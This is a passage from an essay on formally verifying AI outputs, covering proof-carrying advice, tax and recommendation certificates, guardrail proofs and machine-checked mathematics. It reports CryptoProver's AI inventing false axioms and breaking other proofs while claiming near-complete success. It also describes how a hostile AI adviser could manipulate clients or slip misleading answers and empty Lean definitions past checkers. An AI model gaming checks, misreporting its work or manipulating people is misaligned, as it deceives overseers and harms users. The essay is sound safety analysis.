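The difficulty is much greater when the output is advice. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim their framework can already prevent manipulation. They use a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice as an example of something hard to specify. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from an opaque network. "Harm" is also vague, and people will disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues expect similar trouble with requiring an AI never to lie.

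Its appendix offers a definition of harm as a starting point. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. The client who read the three-fact answer about the fund invested $100,000 and had $82,000 a year later. The answer caused harm if the default was to keep the $100,000 and the client would have done so after hearing about the earlier 18% fall.

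That seems right, but a verifier would have to apply the definition before the client read anything, so it would need to predict what this client would do after each possible answer. Somebody would also have to choose the default. The definition depends only on the outcome, not on how the adviser brought it about. If the fund had gained 8.2% that year, the same misleading answer would have counted as harmless, although the client would have unknowingly taken the same risk.

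According to the paper, a model of human behavior probably can't be both understandable and highly accurate, and such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. The paper proposes instead listing the ways a person might behave and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This works well for a pedestrian, who can move only a few meters in a second, because a car can keep clear of everywhere the pedestrian could reach.

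Nobody knows of a similar limit on how far an answer can move someone's beliefs. If the model allows the client to do anything after reading an answer, every answer could lead to something terrible, so the verifier will reject them all. If it allows only sensible reactions, the proof doesn't cover a client whom the adviser manages to mislead. A useful list of allowed reactions would have to fall between these extremes and be right about how people respond to an adviser more persuasive than any they have met.

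The paper's medical adviser example avoids this problem by leaving out the patient's mind. Its world model covers the human body and the environmental factors behind disease, and its specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatments. A proof on those terms might show that a treatment would help, but it wouldn't stop the adviser from describing the side effects in a way that frightened the patient into refusing it. Tegmark and Omohundro do mention persuasion, but their safeguard is to require "proof of humanness" so that bots can't manipulate the media. This checks whether the speaker is human, so it does little about an adviser already known to be an AI.

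A simpler rule, such as requiring as many unfavorable facts as favorable ones, might replace "does not manipulate". The fund's adviser could satisfy it by giving the 8.2% return, the 140 securities, the 1.45% expenses and the two-year condition on the cheaper shares, while still omitting the 18% fall. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it.

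### Replies to the objection

Omohundro and his co-authors have several replies, one of which is to start with easier problems. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can already specify many valuable properties, such as the security of computers, blockchains and private messages, before anyone works out how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". This is a good reason to fund the research, but in giving it they concede the point about advice. Tegmark's group is now verifying the messaging app Signal. A proof could establish that only the recipient can read a message, but the message might still mislead the recipient.

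Engineers can also specify the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in every image, but engineers can require that a self-driving car doesn't hit anyone. The same approach could limit the damage from bad advice. A bank could leave an AI adviser's conversation unspecified and prove that the bank's software never moves more than $5,000 of a client's savings without a second person's approval. This is probably the most useful of the replies against manipulation, because it doesn't require a definition of manipulation. The safeguard fails if the adviser can persuade the second person too.

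Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They fairly point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker when the model has to cover people. It suggests that a superhuman adviser could model its readers accurately, but the readers need a model they can audit. If they accept the adviser's model of them on trust, they no longer have an independent check.

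Finally, AI could help write the specifications by suggesting new ones, criticizing existing ones, or finding cases where two proposed specifications disagree. The last seems especially promising, because a concrete case may be much easier for a person to judge than a page of logic. But an AI with its own aims could choose cases that make the looser specification look better. Bob raised a similar worry when Alice wanted the oracle to suggest theorems.

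### Two impossibility results

Critics might also object that the whole plan is hopeless because no procedure can decide what every program will do. Two recent papers give precise versions of this objection.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper whose programs must never perform a forbidden operation, called "opening the safe". One program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists, but nobody has proved this. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. It passed test runs of up to a million steps, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

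The general theorem says that if a rulebook bases its approvals on evidence a machine can check in finite time, and never approves an unsafe program, it must also fail to approve some safe ones. Running a program for long enough will expose any violation of "never open the safe", but no amount of running proves that none will occur. Requirements to keep a secret or to eventually answer every request are even harder to check, because no such rulebook can list all the violations either.

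Pérez-Acle also shows how to build a safe program that a given reliable rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because the program would find it and open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the safe stays closed. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checker.

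Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system that judges programs cannot be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it is allowed to answer "don't know". A system is accurate if its answers are never wrong, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every case that a person can provably solve.

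In the simplest version of their argument, a program queries the system about whether the program itself always stops. The program runs forever if the system answers yes, and stops at once if it gives any other answer. An accurate system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove this in a couple of lines, but the system itself has to answer "don't know". The same limit applies to whether a program ever enters a state defined in advance as harmful.

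Requiring the producer to supply a proof removes much of this difficulty. Panigrahy and Sharan give their system only a program and require it to find the answer, whereas a proof checker only has to examine the proof it receives. That doesn't take human-level reasoning, so their theorem doesn't rule out a checker that is both accurate and trusted.

If the producer can't prove one version of a program safe, it can also write another that does the same job. Bursuc and colleagues let their models change the code to make the proof easier. Someone who wanted to search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture could remove the instruction that opens the safe.

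Requiring a proof doesn't remove the limit altogether, because proof-carrying code still rejects infinitely many safe programs, as Pérez-Acle notes. But a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and excludes every program it must refuse, and such a list can exist for restricted classes of programs. The loss of coverage is probably small, since people rarely need a program that refers to its own certificate.

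Besides safe programs that nobody can certify, another worry is unsafe programs that pass a test. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among those whose safety could be settled, a test of 128 steps caught every unsafe one. This result gives little assurance about programs from an untrusted AI, because a hostile producer can put the harmful step just after the test ends. That is a reason to demand proofs instead of running longer tests.

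Advice is hard to certify because "misleads the client" has no agreed definition. A checker can read all of a 200-word answer and still have no definition to test it against. Neither theorem explains this difficulty, since the forbidden operation in one paper and the harmful states in the other are already defined. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something. For the fund, one such requirement would be "state the largest one-year fall before recommending it." A checker could enforce this, but someone would first have to know that the fall mattered.

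### Which requests fit

How much useful output survives therefore depends mostly on what people ask for.

| Request | What the world model must describe | What the specification must require | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a program | Allowed inputs and the attacker's abilities | The same results and no listed security flaws | Well |
| Guard a computer login | The software and hardware | No access without valid credentials | Well, unless someone gives a password away |
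| Drive a car | Roads, weather and how people can move | Traffic rules and no collisions | Partly, within known conditions |
| Screen DNA orders | How molecular structure relates to disease | A risk of harm below a fixed limit | Partly, and better for a fixed list of pathogens |
| Recommend a treatment | The patient's body and reaction to the advice | An effective treatment, honestly presented | Poorly, except for narrow medical questions |
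| Advise on retirement savings | Markets, the client's life and the client's reaction | Suitable advice that doesn't mislead | Poorly, except for calculations |

This approach can work for plans as well as programs. A planner can produce routes for warehouse robots and a proof that no two robots will ever occupy the same square if they move as modeled.

This approach could help even the client with retirement savings. An AI could write a verified program to calculate that $100,000 growing at 5% a year, less the fund's 1.45% annual expenses, becomes about $201,000 after 20 years. The proof would cover the arithmetic for any growth rate the client entered. It couldn't establish whether 5% was a reasonable guess, or whether a 60-year-old with no other savings should be in the fund at all.

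## Answers that carry a certificate: tax, policy and recommendation checks

The proof behind the retirement calculator covers every growth rate a client might enter. Someone filing a tax return only needs proof that one number is right for their own income. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that an AI system return a proof with each answer. They call this proof-carrying output and describe it as extending proof-carrying code from fixed programs to answers that change with every request.

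### From a published rule to a ledger

First, a named authority such as a tax office publishes a rule. The rule must be decidable, meaning a program can apply it to any case and always finish with a yes or no. Avni and colleagues call the rule φ, and an answer y complies with it for inputs x exactly when φ(x, y) = 1. The inputs are signed documents and multiple-choice selections, so the adviser has no free text to interpret in its own favor.

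The AI system then sends its answer with a proof that the answer complies. For most rules, the proof is written for a proof assistant such as Rocq. Rules about behavior over time, such as staying two seconds behind the car in front for a whole trip, need a temporal logic, which can express "always" and "until".

Anyone who wants to use the answer first runs an independent checker on the proof. If the proof passes, then before acting on the answer they record a commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the checker's version, the time and the proof in a ledger that only allows additions. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment hides its contents and prevents the person who made it from changing them later. The proof stays private unless an auditor asks for it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a common way to build such a ledger, in which each entry contains a fingerprint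 of the earlier ones, so altering an old entry invalidates every later one.

Avni and colleagues consider the ledger their main security contribution, because a proof alone doesn't stop anyone from later denying what they relied on. If a client loses money, an auditor can establish which rule and documents led to the advice. That may well deter a dishonest company, but the audit happens only after the client has lost money. The ledger also contains only what someone chose to commit. A company could request ten compliant recommendations and commit only the one that earns it the most.

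### A tax return

Suppose a country taxes nothing on the first $12,000 of income, 20% on the next $40,000 and 40% on the rest. A taxpayer submits a signed statement from her employer showing a salary of $58,000. Of this, $46,000 is taxable, so she owes 20% of $40,000 plus 40% of $6,000, or $8,000 + $2,400 = $10,400. The proof applies the rule one step at a time and ends with φ(x, 10,400) = 1. If the adviser answers $9,900 instead, no valid proof exists, so the checker rejects the answer.

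For a rule this simple, the checker could redo the sum, but real tax codes have many overlapping rules. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme cite an IRS estimate that the average American spends $270 and 13 hours on filing. They pair a language model with a symbolic solver, a program that applies formal rules, because a language model alone is poorly suited to a task where mistakes bring costly penalties.

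Suppose the law also lets the taxpayer deduct either a flat $1,000 or her actual work expenses, and she has signed receipts for $3,000. With the flat deduction she owes $10,000, and with the receipts she owes $9,200. Both answers comply with the law. A manipulative adviser could therefore send her the $10,000 answer with a valid proof, and she would pay $800 more than necessary.

The tax office could prevent this by publishing a stronger rule, under which an answer complies only if no permitted choice of deductions gives a lower tax. The rule would still be decidable because the list of choices is finite, and Avni and colleagues allow rules that refer to every item in a bounded range. Only one answer could then pass, as with the request for the factors of 8,051. This seems the best use of proof-carrying output against a manipulative adviser, but someone must first notice that the original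 rule lacks this requirement.

### Three limits

Avni and colleagues state that free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the specification are separate problems and out of scope.

Excluding prose removes most of what people would call advice. An adviser can attach a proof to the figure of $9,200 but not to a paragraph about whether to put more money into a pension. If the adviser adds "so you can throw the receipts away" underneath the figure, the certificate doesn't cover that sentence, though a hurried taxpayer might assume it does.

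The second exclusion matters because a proof can start from a false number. The employer may have typed $58,000 instead of $85,000, and the signature only shows that the number came from the employer. The taxpayer might also leave out the statement from a second job. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* proposes a partial solution in which outside sources sign the facts that a fixed policy needs. If the policy depends on a calculation, such as a drug dose, the system accepts the result only with proof that approved code produced it. This makes it harder for the adviser to invent facts, though the sources can still make mistakes.

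Someone has to write the specification by translating the text of a law into a formula. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test such translations with a round trip. A language model translates a sentence into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and a formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. The researchers evaluated it on Texas's transportation code and its parks and wildlife code.

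They describe agreement between the two versions as evidence of a faithful translation, and it can't be proof. Suppose a law exempts people "aged 65 or over" and the first translation is "age > 65". Translating this back gives "older than 65", and translating that again gives "age > 65". The two versions agree even though both wrongly deny the exemption to 65-year-olds.

### What a certified recommendation proves

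Besides tax and self-driving cars, Avni and colleagues apply their framework to recommendation transparency. A proof can show that a recommendation follows from a published rule and the recorded inputs, but whether the recommendation is good for the recipient depends on the rule.

Suppose a shopping site publishes a formula that gives 70% weight to customer ratings and 30% to the site's commission. Laptop A has a rating of 90 and a commission score of 20, so it gets 63 + 6 = 69 points. Laptop B has a rating of 80 and a commission score of 60, so it gets 56 + 18 = 74 points. The site recommends B and can prove that it applied its formula correctly. Anyone who reads the formula can see that the commission decided the result, which is better than a secret ranking. But a shopper who sees only the words "verified recommendation" may be worse off than with no certificate, because the label makes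 a paid preference look neutral.

Regulators could restrict the formula or the final list. *PCN-Rec* (2026) checks the whole list. One AI agent argues for what the user wants without seeing the site's policy, and another looks for violations of that policy. Every list must then pass a fixed check that doesn't depend on either agent's reasoning. Such a check could guarantee that at most three of ten products are sponsored, but an adviser could still fill the other seven places with unattractive products that make the sponsored ones look better.

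### Certificates for answers drawn from documents

Many AI advisers retrieve passages from a collection of documents and base their answers on them. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) attaches Lean certificates to the calculations around such a system. The certificates establish that a stated calculation holds for the data the AI supplied, for example that the documents support exactly 82.3% of an answer by weight. They aren't meant to establish that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound. *PAGR* (2026), a later paper on retrieval, likewise describes Koomullil's certificates as certificates for steps in a pipeline.

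In one of Koomullil's examples, a medical tool's drug recommendation includes the claim that the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is within the permitted range at 22 mL/min. The drug's official label, which the tool had retrieved, contradicts this. A score that counts only supporting evidence is still 95%, so the recommendation reaches the doctor.

Koomullil's certificate also counts evidence against each claim. It sorts claims into four groups by whether the documents support them, contradict them, do both or do neither. It then adds up the weight of the claims with evidence against them and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a fixed threshold. Lean can guarantee that every answer above the threshold is blocked, but the guarantee takes as given a machine's judgment of how to divide the answer into claims and which passages support them. Koomullil lists these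 judgments among the assumptions that the certificate can't remove.

An adviser can also get a false claim past the threshold by adding true ones. If an answer has 20 claims of equal weight and one is false, the contradicted share is 5%, which a 3% threshold would catch. If the adviser adds 80 true but trivial claims, the share falls to 1% and the answer passes. Blocking any answer with a contradicted claim would prevent this, but it would also wrongly block more answers.

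Koomullil tested the certificate by planting contradictions in HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several passages. The certificate caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block at least 26.6% to catch as many. The difference is large, but Koomullil revised the hypotheses several times before the final run, and a planted contradiction is probably easier to find than a subtle one. The certificate also can't catch a false claim that agrees with corrupted documents.

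In a test of a different certificate, for AI agents that act on files, the system blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden commands. It missed the rest because its written conditions didn't cover them. The log showed which conditions needed extending, which helps when the same attacks return but helps less when an adviser keeps looking for new gaps.

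When an answer fails, Koomullil's system can also keep the certifiable set of claims with the greatest total weight and remove the rest. This preserves much more advice than refusing to answer. But suppose an answer says that a drug lowers blood pressure, that patients take it once a day, and that people with weak kidneys may need a smaller dose. If the system retrieved no passage about kidneys, it may drop the warning and keep the other two claims. The result resembles paltering, though nobody intended it. The system logs what it drops, so the obvious remedy is to show the patient that log, or at least mark where a claim is missing.

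A small change in a question's wording can also change which passages the system retrieves. Another of Koomullil's certificates requires the system's numerical representation of a text to change less when an edit keeps the meaning than when an edit changes it. This held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short questions designed to be difficult. People usually ask advisers short questions, though most aren't designed to be difficult.

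### Testing an answer against a written policy

Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's cloud service, test an AI system's answers against an organization's own rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model translates the organization's policy into logic, optionally with a person's help. When the AI system answers a question, language models translate the answer into the same logic, and a solver tests whether it follows from the policy. Where mistakes would be especially serious, the checker makes several translations and checks that they mean the same thing.

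For example, a policy might give 20 days of parental leave to full-time employees who have worked for at least 12 months and give 30 days' notice. An employee with 14 months of full-time work asks whether she qualifies, and the chatbot answers yes. The solver looks for a case in which the policy and her facts hold but the answer is false. It finds one in which she gives only 10 days' notice, so the answer doesn't follow. The answer doesn't contradict the policy either, since she might give 40 days' notice. If the chatbot changes its answer to "Yes, if you give 30 days' notice," the solver finds no such case and confirms the answer.

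Bayless and colleagues report more than 99% soundness, which means that the system almost never confirms a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. That is impressive for a method that starts with language models reading ordinary text. But soundness alone doesn't determine how useful the system is, because a system that confirmed nothing would never make a false confirmation. Suppose two systems check the same 1,000 statements, 600 of them valid. The first confirms 540 valid statements and 3 invalid ones, and the second confirms 60 valid statements and no invalid ones. Both are more than 99% sound, but the first confirms 90% of the valid statements and the second only 10%.

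Requiring several translations to agree removes more errors but also loses more valid statements. If each of three independent translations has an 80% chance of being right, all three will be right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so about half of the valid statements are lost. An organization considering such a system should therefore ask what share of valid statements it confirms for the organization's own policy, because a short leave policy is much easier to translate than a long insurance contract.

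An answer can be translated perfectly and still mislead. "If you give 30 days' notice, you can take at least 5 days of leave" follows from the policy, because 20 is more than 5, but most employees would conclude that they get about 5 days. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that systems which test only logical validity are bound to miss such cases, because people regularly draw conclusions that the premises don't support. They use research in cognitive science and on how people interpret language to collect types of valid statement that mislead in this way.

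Their remedy is to have a language model check the logically valid output for wording that is likely to lead people to wrong conclusions. Since these models often reason as people do, they may notice when "at least 5" suggests "about 5". This could catch many honest mistakes in wording. It is a weaker defense against a manipulative adviser, because the reader would again rely on an AI system's judgment, and the adviser could look for misleading wordings that the second model accepts.

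### Proof that a filter ran

The word "proof" is also used for systems that prove something about how an answer was produced. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who claims to run a safety filter, or guardrail, on an AI agent's answers. Users can't see whether this is true. Jin and colleagues run the filter and the agent inside a protected area of a computer, whose hardware signs a statement containing fingerprints of the program, the question and the response. A user can compare the fingerprints with the filter's public code and the response on the screen.

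The method detected every simulated attack, including 10 attempts to modify the filter and 100 changes to the response. Checking a signed statement took about 5 milliseconds, and running everything in the protected area made the system about 34% slower on average. The user still has to trust the cloud provider that runs the hardware.

A valid certificate means that a particular response passed through a particular filter, so its usefulness depends on the filter. Jin and colleagues tested two filters. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Loki, which extracts claims from a response and checks them through web searches, correctly recognized 61% of the factual examples. If an adviser could pass on only what Loki labeled factual, readers would lose 39% of the factual material, and about a quarter of what they received would still be wrong, even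 though every certificate was valid.

Those figures come from ordinary examples, and a hostile developer could probably do better at getting misleading answers past the filter. Users can verify the filter only because its code is public, which also lets the developer privately test answers against it until a misleading one passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users this way while presenting a genuine certificate. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

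Anthropic's prototype FlashProve proves which language model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a provider could otherwise switch to a cheaper model, or someone with server access could change the reply, without the customer noticing. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. The proof would help someone who had tested a model carefully and wanted to be sure of getting the same one. If that model gives lopsided advice about funds, the advice will still pass the check, because the proof only shows that the reply came from that model.

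*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes training models to give the checker an interactive proof that each output is correct. A filter's accuracy is an average over many examples, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong. With a sound interactive proof, no model has more than a tiny chance of getting a wrong answer accepted, whatever the question. This guarantee requires a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for a tax bill but not for most advice about money.

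### Eight statements about a mortgage

In an invented example, a couple want to borrow $300,000 over 25 years. They can choose a rate fixed at 5% for five years or a variable rate, currently 4.5%. The table lists eight statements a good human adviser might make and shows what the restriction would do to each.

| The adviser's statement | Category | What the couple would receive |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed loan costs $1,753.77 a month | Provable | The same statement with a proof |
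| Leaving within two years costs 3% of the balance | Checkable against data | The clause in the loan contract |
| You're eligible | Checkable against data | "You meet the lender's published criteria," with the payslips used |
| Variable rates have risen over the last three years | Checkable against data | The central bank's figures |
| Rates will reach 6% next year | Lost | Nothing |
| Your jobs are secure | Lost | Nothing |
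| A fixed rate will give you peace of mind | Sayable only as "if you value this, then that" | "If a steady payment is worth $86 a month to you, the fixed rate provides one for five years" |
| Take the fixed rate | Sayable only as "if you value this, then that" | "If you'd rather pay $86 more a month now than risk a higher payment later, take the fixed rate" |

The monthly payment is provable because it follows from the formula P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>), where P is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate (0.05 ÷ 12) and n is the number of payments (300). The same formula gives $1,667.50 for the variable loan at its current rate, a difference of $86. Eligibility would suit proof-carrying output well if the lender publishes exact criteria. If a loan officer can refuse anyone who seems risky, the adviser can certify only that the couple meet the published criteria.

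A human adviser who says "take the fixed rate" has already weighed the chance of higher rates, the couple's jobs and how much uncertainty would worry them. The conditional version leaves that weighing to the couple. Some couples would welcome this, and it protects them from an adviser with its own reasons for preferring the fixed loan, but others went to an adviser because they couldn't judge the risk themselves.

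### Measuring what survives

Coverage depends on which statements count as verifiable. Only one of the eight is provable, which fits the view in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. Including the three that data can confirm raises coverage to 50%, and also including the two conditional statements raises it to 75%.

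But the statements aren't equally useful. Suppose the couple divide 100 points among the statements according to how much each would help. They give the monthly payment and the penalty 10 each, eligibility 15 and past rates 5. The forecast and job security get 15 each, peace of mind 10 and the final recommendation 20. The first four add up to 40 points. The conditional statements add between 0 and 30 more, depending on how easily the couple can judge whether the conditions hold. So coverage is between 40% and 70%, and it would be lower for a couple who had already worked out the payments online.

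A simple count is also easy to inflate. If the adviser added 12 provable payments for slightly different loan amounts, 16 of 20 statements would survive without any conditional ones. Coverage would rise from 50% to 80%, but the couple would be no better informed.

A more reliable measure would compare decisions. Researchers could give some borrowers no advice, some an honest adviser's full advice and some only the part that passes the checker, then count how many in each group choose the loan that suits their circumstances. If the results were 50%, 80% and 65%, the restricted advice would have kept half the benefit of the full advice. Researchers would have to decide which loan suited each borrower, but they could do that before anyone saw the advice.

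The same experiment could include an adviser whose goal is to sell one of the loans. It can't forecast rates, but it can prove what the couple would pay at any rate it picks. If the variable rate stayed at 6%, they would pay $1,932.90 a month, which makes the fixed loan look $179 cheaper. If it stayed at 4%, they would pay $1,583.51, which makes the fixed loan look $170 more expensive. Both calculations would pass any checker, and the adviser could show whichever one helped its sale.

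## Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Only one of the eight statements about the mortgage, the monthly payment, could come with a proof. In mathematics, nearly every claim could in principle, so restricting an adviser to verifiable claims ought to rule out fewer useful claims there than in any other subject. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies published enough machine-written mathematics to test this.

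### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that came largely from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and many of the proofs also exist in Lean.

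Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 of the 372. A reader who accepted only complete machine-checked proofs would have had to reject the other 216 or so, more than half of the release, even though mathematics suits the restriction better than any other subject. That number may fall, since OpenAI says it will add Lean proofs as it obtains them.

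OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and concedes that the unformalized results may contain faults, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) traces this to a sign error that invalidated one manuscript's central argument and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

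Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be right or fixable. He also expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Some of the unverified manuscripts are hard to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

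### A true theorem about the wrong numbers

Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the English statement it is meant to express, and one faulty definition can make the formal version of a very hard problem trivial to prove.

A perfect number equals the sum of its divisors, leaving out the number itself. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Whether any odd number is perfect is one of the oldest questions in mathematics. Suppose an adviser announces that there are no odd perfect numbers, and sends a proof of this statement that Lean accepts:

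```
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem no_odd_perfect (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) (hp : IsPerfect n) : Even n
```

The first line defines a perfect number, and the second states that every perfect number above 1 is even. But in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, "n.divisors" includes n itself. Every n above 1 has at least the divisors 1 and n, which add up to n + 1, so no number above 1 fits the definition. The theorem is true only because it applies to no numbers, and the adviser could just as easily have proved any other claim about perfect numbers above 1, such as that they all equal 7.

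A reader can catch this without looking at the proof, by trying the definition on a number known to be perfect, such as 6. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12, so 6 isn't perfect by this definition. Mathlib has another function, "properDivisors", that leaves out n. If the reader uses that instead, the formal statement matches the English one, and the adviser's short proof no longer works.

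A hostile adviser could prepare for such a test by writing a definition that leaves out n but adds up only divisors of 10,000 or less. This definition gives the right answer for every number up to 20,000, including the perfect numbers 6, 28, 496 and 8,128. But those divisors can never add up to more than 50,005,000, so no larger number can count as perfect, and a question about infinitely many numbers becomes a search that a computer can finish. To catch this, the reader has to look at the definition and ask what the 10,000 is for, which is easy in a single line but much harder when a theorem depends on hundreds of definitions.

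Leech and colleagues report that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. Until somebody does, the 42% may include results for which Lean verified a different theorem from the one advertised.

### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

Even when the formal statement is right, the proof Lean checked may not be the one people read. On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's system had a proof after 88 hours and that a second model formalized it in another 17.

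Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the formal proof with the written one and found that they don't correspond. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result. The two versions also sum different series to reach their bounds. A mathematician who used the written lemma would therefore be relying on a claim that the accompanying Lean code doesn't establish. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

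They give a small example of how such a mismatch can arise. The polynomial x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>. This factorization is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When the user asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true, but the user still has a faulty argument and may now believe that a machine has verified it. A sign error in a manuscript could survive in the same way if the AI system formalizing the manuscript corrected the sign only in the Lean version.

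Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no computer can do in every case. Like the impossibility results for certifying programs, this limit applies to methods that must handle every possible text. A mathematician can still compare one lemma with its formal version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

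Hansen thinks the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI has suggested its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the code still establishes whether the equations can break down, but readers who want to learn a new method from the paper no longer have assurance that the method works, and may have trouble following it anyway. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

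### Proofs that rest on invented assumptions

An AI system can also get a proof accepted by quietly assuming part of what it was supposed to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, which writes proofs that encryption software meets its contracts. A contract states what a function may assume when it starts and what it must guarantee when it finishes.

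In an early version, most of the rules against cheating were only instructions in the AI's prompt. The system reported that it had proved nearly everything. A manual audit then found that some of its proofs rested on axioms it had made up, most of them false, and that others had broken other proofs in the library. The checker's output for each separate piece of work had shown nothing wrong. Software enforced one rule, that the AI couldn't change the statements it was proving, and the AI never broke it.

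The finished system starts from contracts that people write and the AI can't alter. Automatic checks, which Sun and colleagues call gates, reject any work that weakens a fixed statement, adds an axiom or breaks another part of the library. With these gates in place, the system verified all of a widely used library. The gates block only the kinds of failure the researchers thought of. The result also depends on the quality of the contracts, and it doesn't establish, for instance, that the encryption is secure.

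CryptoProver may still generate its own intermediate statements, and some could be as empty as the theorem about perfect numbers. This does little harm, because an empty intermediate step won't help to prove a fixed contract. Similarly, in mathematics, a reader who has checked the final statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms can ignore everything in between, however long.

### Fixing the statement and reviewing it

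Defenders of machine-checked proofs can therefore reply that most of these problems are easily remedied by fixing the statement first and having independent people review the definitions. An impressive example came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis itself takes one sentence to state: apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, has real part 1/2.

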